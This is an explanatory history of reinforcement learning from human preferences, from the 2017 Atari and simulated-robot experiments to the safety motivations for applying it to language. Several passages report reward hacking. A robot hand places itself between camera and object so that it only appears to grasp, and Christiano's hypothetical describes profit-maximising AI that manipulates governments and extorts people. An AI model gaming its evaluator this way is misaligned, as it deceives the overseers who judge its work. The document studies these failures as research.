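# How learning from human preferences moved from Atari games and simulated robots to language models, 2017 to 2019

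## Rewards, human judgements and language models: the background

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI system in which people judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second program learns to predict those judgements, and the system then learns to behave in ways the program predicts people will judge favourably. Its modern form goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which a team from two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, trained Atari-playing programs and simulated robots using people's choices between short video clips. Two years later, an OpenAI team used much the same method to train GPT-2, a program that writes text, using people's choices between passages.

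### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal, called the reward. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as its running example. At each time step, the program playing the game, called the agent, receives the current screen image, or a stack of recent images that show movement. It picks one action from a fixed list of joystick moves. The game then advances, and the reward is any points the move earned. One run from start to finish is an episode.

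The rule by which the agent picks its moves is the policy. For each situation, a policy gives a probability to every available action: 60% for a jump, say, 30% for a step left, and so on. In modern work the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's numerical weights so that the expected total reward over an episode goes up:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

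Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$, and $T$ the number of steps in the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point received a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point received now.

An untrained network plays more or less at random. Policy gradient methods, a family of algorithms used in both the 2017 and 2019 experiments, let the agent play, then adjust the network's weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. The agent needs a lot of play and at least some reward to learn. Montezuma's Revenge is notoriously hard because an agent can wander for a long time without earning any points.

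### Where the reward comes from

Unlike video games, most tasks people want done do not come with a score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear how to write one. A simple function that roughly captures the goal will often produce behaviour that scores well but is not what anybody wanted.

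It is hard to write a reward function even for a backflip. Suppose a programmer gives a simulated robot points for rotating backwards. The robot could earn them by rolling along the floor. If the programmer adds points for height, the robot might do best by leaping and landing on its head, so the programmer must also reward landing upright and decide how to weigh that against height. A reward for good summaries of news articles is harder still to write. Points for brevity and for words in common with the article would favour a string of copied keywords, and no one has a formula for "accurate, and covers what matters". In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) see the main risk of learning preferences for language models in this move from control problems to language. An engineer who tunes a controller can often name a clear measure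 of success, such as the least energy spent over an episode. They argue that notions of value in language are harder to compute or simply vague.

One way round the problem is imitation learning, in which the agent learns from a record of a person performing the task. The agent can copy the person's action in each situation, which researchers call behavioural cloning. Or it can infer a reward function under which the person's actions are the best choices and then train on that, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Copying can work well. Zhang and colleagues describe a small drone that learned to fly down a forest trail from footage shot by cameras on a hiker. A known weakness of copying is that small errors lead the agent into situations the demonstrator never met, where it makes more errors.

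The bigger limitation is that somebody has to be able to perform the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that many robots have more moving parts than a person could operate with any simple set of controls. Someone who can't control such a robot may still easily recognise when it performs well. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a sports coach, who can't match the athlete but can still give helpful feedback.

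A person's judgement can be a rating, such as "good", "bad" or "seven out of ten", or a preference comparison, in which the person picks the best of two or more samples. Christiano and colleagues found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Knox and Stone had suspected, but not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same behaviour earns a lower rating later. This may partly explain why comparisons are easier, since someone comparing two samples side by side at least judges both by the same standard. However, a comparison carries very little information (one bit, if there are two samples and no ties) and does not show how much better the preferred sample was.

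A deep reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people can judge. Instead, a network called a reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements and then scores any further behaviour. The policy trains on those scores, so people need to look at only a small share of what it does. For text, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that maps a pair of input and output texts to a single number.

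### Turning comparisons into scores

There is an obvious gap here. The reward model has to output scores, and the people supplied none, only choices. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each sample a score $r$. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(r_A)}{\exp(r_A)+\exp(r_B)}$$

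This formula is closely related to the Elo system in chess, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. Here, the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one sample over the other. For a video clip, $r$ is the sum of the rewards at each moment, while for a piece of text it is usually one score for the whole.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) justifies the formula by deriving it from a model of a noisy judge. The judge perceives each option's true score plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Under this model, a person can answer the same question differently on different days, and is most likely to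 do so when the two samples are close in quality.

Suppose a reward model gives summary A a score of 1.0 and summary B a score of 0.0. Since $e^{1}\approx 2.718$ and $e^{0}=1$, the predicted probability that a labeler (a person paid to make such comparisons) prefers A is $2.718/3.718$, or about 73%. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labeler's actual choice. The penalty is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the labeler picks A, and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the labeler picks B, which the model gave a probability of 27%.

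Training moves the scores in the direction that reduces the penalty, by an amount proportional to the error, which is the probability the model gave to the option the labeler rejected. If the labeler picks B, the error is 0.73. With a step size of one half, A's score falls from 1.0 to about 0.63 and B's rises from 0.0 to about 0.37, which lowers the predicted preference for A from 73% to 57%. If the labeler picks A, the error is only 0.27, so the scores move less, to about 1.13 and −0.13, and the predicted preference for A rises from 73% to 78%.

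(In a real reward model the scores are not free-standing numbers that one can nudge separately. Training adjusts the network's weights, which all samples share, so a correction to one summary also shifts the scores of similar ones. That is why a few thousand comparisons can say something useful about behaviour that nobody has looked at.)

Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0. A reward model's output therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 5 means nothing on its own. Because the model gives each sample a single number, it can represent a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or two groups of people with opposite tastes, only as noise. Its predicted probabilities are also too high when the scores are far apart. A difference of 5 gives a prediction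 of 99.3%, but a tired labeler will hit the wrong key more often than once in 150 tries.

### Language models, and writing as a series of actions

A language model is a network that takes in some text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "learning" may be a single token, or it may be "learn" followed by "-ing". The set of all tokens a model can use is its vocabulary, which in Llama 3, a model from Meta, has about 128,000 entries. To write, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, the program picks one according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole passage $y$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $m$ tokens:

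$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{1}, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Models get this ability from pretraining. The network starts with random weights and learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. The penalty is again the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, here the token that came next. No one has to label the text. Llama 3 was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues; GPT-2, in 2019, had far less.

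Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which may not be what the reader wants. Lambert gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since lists of questions are common enough in its training text. Fine-tuning trains the model further, starting from the pretrained weights, for a narrower purpose. It can use demonstrations, which are examples of good answers written by people, and it can also use reinforcement learning.

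This requires treating writing as a kind of game. The formula above uses $\pi$, the same symbol used earlier for the policy, because a language model is already a policy, in that it gives a probability to every available action in the current situation.

| | Atari game | Writing text |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy receives | recent pictures on the screen | the prompt and the text so far |
| Action | a joystick move | the next token |
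| What the action changes | whatever the game's rules dictate | the text grows by one token |
| Episode | one run of the game | one finished passage |
| Reward | points during play | usually one score at the end |
| Policy before training | random | already writes fluent text |

Lambert prefers to treat the entire passage as a single action, since the score applies to all of it and nothing outside the model intervenes between tokens. Each episode then has one decision and no discounting. In practice, the two descriptions lead to much the same training. The differences in the last two rows of the table matter more. Fine-tuning can damage the many skills a language model already has, whereas a randomly initialised Atari player has none to lose. A finished passage also has no built-in score. For some years, researchers had used automatic scores as the reward when training text models by reinforcement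 learning, but these scores have the same problem as the hand-written rewards above.

### Learning from human judgements before 2017

None of the ingredients was new in 2017, but earlier researchers had combined them only on small problems. In TAMER, Knox and Stone's system, a trainer watched the agent and pressed one key for good and another for bad. A linear model over features of the situation learned to predict the key presses, and the agent took the action with the highest predicted approval, without adding up future rewards. Nine people trained it to play Tetris. After two practice runs each, their agents cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. This was faster learning than any earlier program had shown, though the best programs reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson,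 Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used comparisons between two short runs from the same starting point, on four standard control problems with at most 20 features each. A program that knew the target behaviour made the comparisons instead of a person. On Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, 50 well-chosen comparisons were as effective as more than 500 random ones. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had a simulated expert rank each whole run against the best one so far and fitted a linear score to the rankings. It needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning on Mountain Car and on a toy model of cancer drug dosing. Two years later, *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, proposed the same loop as a general way to program computers, in which the user only judges pairs of solutions and the system allows for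 the user's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach as the two Akrour papers, and describe those problems as small ones where the reward could be linear in hand-coded features. That description doesn't quite fit APRIL, which built its features by clustering raw sensor data, but its score was still linear and its largest policy network had 397 weights.

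## The 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues tried to make this loop of judging, modelling and training work with deep neural networks, on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and on games that the agent received only as images. Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei did the work at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano recalls that he considered using only synthetic labels, which are comparisons answered by a program with access to the true reward. Amodei, his manager, convinced him that it would be more compelling to go straight to human feedback. The team used both, which makes it possible to distinguish some of the method's own limits from those of the people supplying the labels.

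### Three processes running side by side

The system contains two neural networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes keep them up to date:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward, where the reward at each moment is whatever the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of trajectory segments, clips of one to two seconds, from the policy's behaviour and sends them to a labeler, who picks the better clip.
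3. Supervised training refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

These processes run asynchronously. The policy keeps playing while the labeler thinks, and it receives new versions of the reward model as they become ready.

Amodei used the game Pong to explain the loop in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). At first the agent moves at random, and the labeler picks a clip in which it happens to win a point over one in which it loses a point. As the agent improves, the labeler judges finer differences, and those judgments refine the reward model. A mistake in the reward model shows up in the agent's behaviour, so the labeler has a chance to see it and vote against it.

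### What the labelers saw

Most of the labellers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. A web page showed them two clips side by side, and they answered with the arrow keys, pressing left or right to choose a clip, up for a tie, and down for "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The general rule was to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and the team added a line or two for each task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the centre of the body should move to the right, and if the clips were about equal on that, labellers should pick the one where the body was higher. Before labelling an Atari game, contractors had to play it for five minutes, because short clips of an unfamiliar game are hard to understand.

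Labelers also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. In the earlier system of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, both runs began in the same state, so the starting point did not affect the comparison. Christiano and colleagues could not reset their environments to any situation they chose, so the two clips almost never started alike. One agent might have more lives left or be on a later level. Under the instructions, labelers were to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead when it began, and as bad if it might contain even one frame of the agent dying.

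Short clips also reduced the human time needed for each comparison. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag had asked people to judge whole runs. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that line of work, using less than ten times as much human time.

### From choices to a reward at every step

A labeler chooses between whole clips, but the policy needs a reward at every time step. The reward model $\hat r$ therefore scores each step separately, from the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$, and the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula is the sum $\sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$. The labels don't show which moment in a clip decided the choice, so the network has to learn this from many comparisons. If labelers consistently prefer clips in which the ball passes the opponent's paddle, whatever else the clips contain, the steps around that event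 end up with high scores. The sum has no discount factor, so the formula assumes that the labeler doesn't care when in the clip something good happens.

Training then minimises

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \Big( m \log \hat P + (1-m)\log (1-\hat P) \Big)$$

Here $\hat P$ is the predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first clip of a pair to the second, and $m$ records the labeler's answer. If the labeler picked the first clip, $m=1$, and the loss is the same negative logarithm as in the summary example. If the labeler picked the second, $m=0$, and for a tie $m$ is one half. Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.5 for the first clip and 0 for the second, which gives the first an 82% chance of being preferred. The loss for a tie is then 0.95, and training can reduce it to 0.69 by making the two sums equal. The system discards "can't tell" answers.

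To allow for labelers who hit the wrong key, the team assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which amounts to

$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

The correction keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. When the scores differ by 5, it lowers the prediction from 99.3% to 94.4% and reduces the loss from a labeling mistake from 5.0 to 2.9, so a careless answer changes the network less.

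The reward model averages the outputs of three networks, called an ensemble. Each trains on its own random draw from the comparisons, made with replacement, so some comparisons appear several times in a network's data and others not at all. The system holds back about 37% of the data from each network to check it. It raises or lowers a penalty on large weights to keep the loss on this held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data, which stops the network from memorising a few hundred answers. For the robots, each network has two layers of 64 units. For Atari, each network processes the last four screen images, at 84 by 84 pixels, with four convolutional layers, the standard building block for image recognition.

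The system also uses the three networks to choose which pairs of clips to send to the labeler. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the labeler's choice, and sends the pairs on which the predictions differ most. A pair is sent if the networks put the chance that the labeler prefers the first clip at 90%, 50% and 10%, but probably not if all three put it at 50%, since they then all rate the clips about equally good. The team called this a crude approximation to the ideal method, which would choose pairs by the expected value of the information in the labeler's answer.

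The stream of questions thins out as training goes on. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons come from the untrained policy's random movements, and after that the rate falls in proportion to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is the number of frames so far. The rate has halved after 2 million frames and is down to a quarter after 6 million. For Atari the corresponding constant is 5 million, the first 500 comparisons come from the untrained policy, and the reward model trains on those before the policy starts learning at all, so that an untrained reward model can't push the policy into a habit it never loses. The Atari system also keeps only the latest 3,000 labels. Some labels have to come early, because the policy can learn nothing from a bad reward model, and some have to come late, because a better policy gets into situations that earlier clips never showed.

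### Training the policy on a moving target

In principle, any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used with a reward model. The team chose policy gradient methods because they work well even when the reward model keeps changing and the same move may earn a different reward an hour later. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), with sixteen copies of the game running in parallel. A2C learns to estimate how much reward to expect from each situation and makes actions that turn out better than expected more likely. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far a single update can change the policy.

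The researchers used standard settings for both algorithms and adjusted only TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for varying the choice of actions. They adjusted the bonus because the reward model changes during training, and a policy that has settled firmly on one way of moving won't try another that now scores higher.

They also rescaled the reward model's output to an average of zero and a fixed spread, since comparisons determine neither. If this step goes wrong, a reward model can correctly predict which clip people prefer and still be useless to train on. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes training runs that failed for a couple of months because of a fault in how he normalised rewards and pixel data, although his reward model predicted preferences with good accuracy throughout.

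### Hiding the score

For a fair test, the agent had to learn its goal only from comparisons, but the standard versions of these tasks reveal the goal in several places. Atari games show the score on the screen, so the team blacked out that area in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

The end of an episode is a subtler clue to the desired behavior. Simulated robot tasks normally stop when the robot falls over. If the agent's rewards are mostly positive, it can collect more by staying upright and prolonging the episode, even if nobody has said whether falling is bad. The team removed this clue by letting the simulation continue and replacing the early stop with a penalty in the true reward, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or when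 a game ended, so that play looked like one continuous episode.

The standard robot tasks deduct points for using too much force at the joints. The team removed this penalty because people can't see that force in a video.

These precautions kept information about the reward from reaching the agent, but the labelers were told the goal. Their instruction for the Cheetah robot, "Move to the right as fast as possible", nearly states that task's reward function in words. The benchmark results therefore measure how well an agent can learn a known goal from a model trained on people's choices. They can't show that people can convey a goal that nobody has managed to state explicitly.

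### Eight robot tasks

The robot tasks ranged from balancing a single pendulum, which was about as hard as the tasks in earlier research, to making a four-legged robot called Ant walk. For each task, the team compared training on 700 human labels with training on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic labels and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They measured every policy by the true reward, which the policies trained on labels had not received during training.

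With 700 labels, training on the learned reward worked nearly as well as training on the true reward on all eight tasks, although it was less stable. Human labels were typically only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, ranging from half as effective to equally effective depending on the task. On Ant, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told labelers to prefer a robot that stands upright. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and less helpful.

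With 1,400 synthetic labels, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, which is odd because the labels were only comparisons based on that reward. The team suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward, so the policy got positive feedback earlier. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared in December 2017, wasn't satisfied with this explanation and asked for a more rigorous analysis. In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues added that the cause might also be subtle changes in the relative scale of rewards, or the entropy bonus. They didn't settle the question, and it would be unwise to read the result as evidence that comparisons are generally better than a true reward.

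The evidence from human labels is weaker than the evidence from synthetic ones. Each synthetic curve averages five runs, while each human curve is a single run. On Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers did the labelling, for lack of time, and on Hopper a contractor strayed from the labelling schedule, which made progress irregular. A single run is weak evidence in this field because identical settings can succeed or fail by chance. Rahtz took settings that had already worked on a simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and ran them three more times, but only one run succeeded. The general finding probably holds, because a broad pattern across eight tasks is harder to explain by chance than any one curve, but the exact ranking of human and synthetic labels on a given task could be wrong.

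### Seven Atari games

The Atari results were more mixed. Labelers supplied 5,500 comparisons per game. The team again trained with synthetic labels for comparison, averaging those results over three runs, but did only one run per game with human labels.

| Game | What labelers should look for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | shoot enemy ships, don't get shot | 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched the true reward |
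| Pong | get the ball past the opponent's paddle | 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched the true reward |
| Seaquest | shoot fish and submarines, pick up divers, don't run out of air | synthetic labels ended near the true reward but learned more slowly |
| Q*bert | change the colour of blocks, don't fall off or run into enemies | synthetic labels ended near the true reward; with human labels the agent never beat the first level |
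| Space Invaders | shoot enemy ships, don't get shot | synthetic labels fell short of the true reward, but the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | break blocks, don't drop the ball | synthetic labels fell short, with a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | pass cars, don't get passed | synthetic labels learned poorly; human labels beat the true reward |

On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have been less effective because people make mistakes, contractors working on the same run may disagree, and contractors worked at uneven hours, so many labels could come from one brief phase of the agent's learning.

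Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks, posed a different problem. Human judges could find clips of under two seconds confusing. The short length didn't affect the synthetic labeler, which just added up the points in each clip. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games, such as Q\*bert and Breakout.

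Enduro is a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking other cars. An agent steering at random hardly ever overtakes anyone, so the game's reward and synthetic labels based on it give the agent almost nothing to learn from. People tended to prefer any clip in which the car was getting closer to passing another, which gave the agent something to improve on from the beginning. The agent trained on these preferences beat A2C trained on the game's own reward and, according to Leike and colleagues, eventually reached a superhuman level. The advantage was partly specific to the algorithm, because DQN, an earlier DeepMind method, had reached comparable results using only the game's own points.

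### Backflips and other tasks without a score

The method is meant to teach behaviors that have no score, though benchmarks with a hidden score are useful for measurement. The team tried three behaviors without a score. The Hopper robot learned to do a series of backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them, from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, although changes in the background disrupted this.

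Here the researchers did all the labelling themselves, and the only measure of success was whether the videos looked right. The results therefore show that such goals are achievable, but they are weaker evidence that someone outside the team could have taught them.

The backflip became the best-known result of the project, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds some detail. While the evaluator spent under an hour clicking, the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience, at much faster than real time. For comparison, the researchers wrote a reward function for a backflip by hand, which took them two hours. It multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grows with height, with the effort at the joints and with backward movement:

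$$\text{reward} = \text{backroll}\times(1 + 0.3\,\text{height} + 0.1\,\text{vel\_act} + 0.05\,\text{backslide})$$

The robot trained on this formula did flip, though less elegantly in the researchers' view. This somewhat weakens the claim by Christiano and colleagues that it is unclear how to engineer a reward for these behaviours, since experts managed it for the backflip in two hours. Training on comparisons produced a nicer flip in about half the time, and the person making them didn't need to know anything about joint velocities.

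### What it cost

Christiano and colleagues reported that people had to look at less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, though the figure is about 0.1% in the abstract on the conference's website. As a rough check, 5,500 pairs of 25-step Atari clips contain 275,000 time steps, or 0.55% of the 50 million in a full training run. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of video out of 70 hours, or about 1%. The 0.1% figure looks a little low, but by either figure people can skip nearly everything the agent does.

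Renting a machine with 16 processors and one graphics card to train on one Atari game for a day cost about $25. Five thousand labels took about five hours, which comes to $36 at the US minimum wage. Since the two amounts were already similar, the team argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. The estimate covers one successful run and leaves out all the work that came before it. Rahtz, working alone with his university's computers and two cloud services, planned to spend three months on his reproduction, but it took eight months and about $850. He spent most of that time debugging rather than writing the program.

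### Which parts of the method mattered

The team tested what each component contributed by removing one at a time and retraining. All of these runs used synthetic labels, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

The most instructive failure came from a test of offline data collection, in which the reward model learned only from comparisons gathered at the start and the policy then trained on it with no further corrections. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, resulting in rallies that could repeat the same sequence forever. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because a beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so early clips often show the ball getting past the agent's paddle but very rarely show it getting past the opponent's.

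Leike gave a more general explanation in a podcast interview, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). As the policy improves, it reaches situations unlike those in the labelled clips, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Neural networks are bad at estimating their own uncertainty, so the model still gives confident scores. Some of these will be too high, and training pushes the policy towards whatever behaviour earns high scores. Leike and colleagues call the result reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. When asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar behaviour and request help, Leike thought it was worth trying but said the team hadn't done so. Instead, they kept collecting human feedback throughout training.

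Christiano and colleagues found that comparing clips worked much better than comparing single frames. They tested this only on the robot tasks, where matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons of single frames. A longer clip gives more information per comparison but less per frame, so the best length depends on the labelers' time. People need a moment to understand even a very short clip, but beyond a certain length, the time they need grows in step with the length of the clip. The team aimed for the shortest clip at which that steady growth began, and chose one to two seconds. In the conference version, they wrote that in early experiments, shorter clips saved hardly any labeling time.

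The team also tried training the reward model on scores instead of preferences. The program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Scores contain strictly more information, but comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. This is probably because rewards in those tasks vary greatly in size, so a network trained to predict them mostly learns to fit the largest ones, while a comparison depends only on which total is greater. In the Atari games, where the team had reduced all rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better. Since the program's scores were perfectly accurate, the test shows only that comparisons can be easier for the network to learn from. The team also found comparisons easier for people, but they based this on their own experience of labelling and gave no measurements.

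Choosing questions by the disagreement between the three networks worked less well than hoped, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Well-chosen questions had helped Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli a great deal, but their problems were small enough to allow a full statistical account of the system's uncertainty. Disagreement between three networks trained on overlapping data is a much rougher measure. It may also be highest for unusual clips that provide little information about ordinary behaviour.

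### The robot hand that only seemed to grasp

The Pong failure came from a lack of labels, but OpenAI also described a different kind of failure that doesn't appear in the paper. A robot was supposed to grasp an object while an evaluator watched through a camera. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The video gave little indication of depth, so this looked much the same as a real grasp.

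In this case the reward model may have correctly predicted what the evaluator would approve of, but the evaluator approved of the wrong thing. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. That worked because they already knew what was wrong and could see it once they had a better view. OpenAI concluded more generally that the algorithm is only as good as the evaluator's sense of which behaviour looks correct. The post gives no numbers for the grasping task, so we don't know how often this happened or how many labels it took.

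### Reviews, reuse and limits

The three conference reviewers disagreed about how new Christiano and colleagues' work was. One called it a trivial extension of existing methods to larger problems. Another found it generally interesting and technically sound but hesitated to accept it because its main contribution seemed to be using neural networks on harder tasks. The third recommended acceptance and expected the paper to get a lot of attention. The criticism that the method was not new is largely fair, and the team described their main contribution as scale. But Rahtz had trouble getting the method to work again even though it was already known, which suggests that the extension was not trivial.

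The favourable reviewer also asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. The experiments don't really answer this, because they measure how well the policy performs. A policy can do well even if the reward model is wrong about most possible behaviour, as long as the model was right about what the policy was doing at each stage of training. The offline test suggests that the policy's performance and the reward model's accuracy do differ in practice.

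In August 2017 OpenAI released a version of the system for others to use, described in *Gathering human feedback*. The release included the reward model, a web page for comparing clips, and an example agent with a choice of three learning algorithms. Excluding the agents, it was less than 1,000 lines of code.

Amodei told 80,000 Hours that the work was "just one little bit of progress" on one safety problem and still had to scale. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), he said the results were limited to very simple environments. He suggested that people might convey more in less time by pointing to the part of the screen they liked or giving feedback in words. He thought the method might be useful for tasks where a reward is hard to put into numbers, such as driving, organising events, technical support and writing.

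## Why safety researchers wanted to work with language, 2016 to 2019

Video clips were enough to teach a robot a backflip, because anyone can see whether it lands on its feet. The safety researchers who took the method to text were thinking ahead to work that nobody can judge by watching. They made their case for language piecemeal, in papers, talks and interviews. Put together, it has five steps:

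1. Powerful AI may come from methods that already exist, so researchers can start making it safe now.
2. The simplest way to do that is to train it on people's evaluations of its behaviour.
3. People can't evaluate work that is beyond them.
4. The proposed remedies have machines give people reasons to judge by, and people reason with one another in language.
5. Whether this works depends on real people and real models, so somebody has to try it.

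### Powerful AI from known methods

In an online essay in November 2016, Paul Christiano argued that researchers should prepare for "prosaic AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work that people do. A prosaic AGI could replicate human behaviour, but its builders would have made it by combining known learning algorithms with data, computing power and a lot of adjustment, without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Christiano put the chance of this above 10%. He noted that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required someone to understand how thinking works.

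He expected reinforcement learning to produce such a system, and his example was a company run by software that learns to maximise profit. The company might make cheaper goods than its human competitors. If it were capable enough, it would also profit from swaying governments and extorting or manipulating people. The shareholders might still collect the proceeds as long as they controlled the hardware and the reward signal. But nobody knew how to make the company serve their broader interests, because reinforcement learning optimises a signal that is easy to calculate. People could agree to use only weaker systems that they could control, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain economically, and a few defectors might overtake everybody else.

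Christiano thought there was little to gain by waiting until the AI existed to make it safe. The known proposals for alignment, which means getting AI systems to reliably do what people want, hardly depended on the details that engineers would learn by building it. Even if the right approach did depend on the network architecture, and the most likely architecture had probability $p$, someone who worked on that one today would be doing relevant work with probability $p$. Knowing the architecture in advance would therefore make the work at most $1/p$ times as productive, or four times if $p = 1/4$. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter about ten times more if powerful AI arrived within fifteen years than if it came later, and that an early AGI was more likely to be prosaic.

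Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematical foundations of safe AI, believed that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that people had to understand intelligence much more deeply first. Christiano replied that "nobody can solve this" is a claim about every possible solution, like the claim that nobody can break into a given computer, and that the arguments for it were nowhere near strong enough. He added that if MIRI's researchers were right, this was worth establishing, because people would then know that they couldn't catch up on safety after building the AI and would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from DeepMind, argued that even a complete solution to MIRI's theoretical problems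 would leave a gap between the theory and working agents. These replies give good reasons to study prosaic AGI whoever is right, but they are not evidence that anyone can align it.

Christiano's essay was about reinforcement learning agents and did not single out language models. An agent that plays Atari games is as good an example of a known method as one that writes, so nothing so far gives a reason to work with language. The case for language came from a later question about how people could supervise reinforcement learning agents at all.

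### Training on human evaluations

The evidence that Christiano saw human evaluation as the simplest strategy comes partly from his later recollection. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he says he already held this view in 2015. Under this strategy, people, perhaps with help from AI systems, would rate a model's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and training would favour the actions they rated highly. The alternatives he had in mind were attempts to formally specify what people value, or to define properties such as "low impact".

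He also says he expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to correct. The more elaborate methods he hoped would help all had to learn from slow, expensive human feedback, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version was impractical. On this account, the Atari and robot experiments tested a component that the more elaborate methods would need.

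Christiano wrote this while defending his own work against critics, so it calls for some caution, but documents from 2018 are consistent with it. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei planned to use a reward model like the 2017 one in place of the human judge most of the time. Geoffrey Irving, the first author, had joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and was the most enthusiastic of the group about language.

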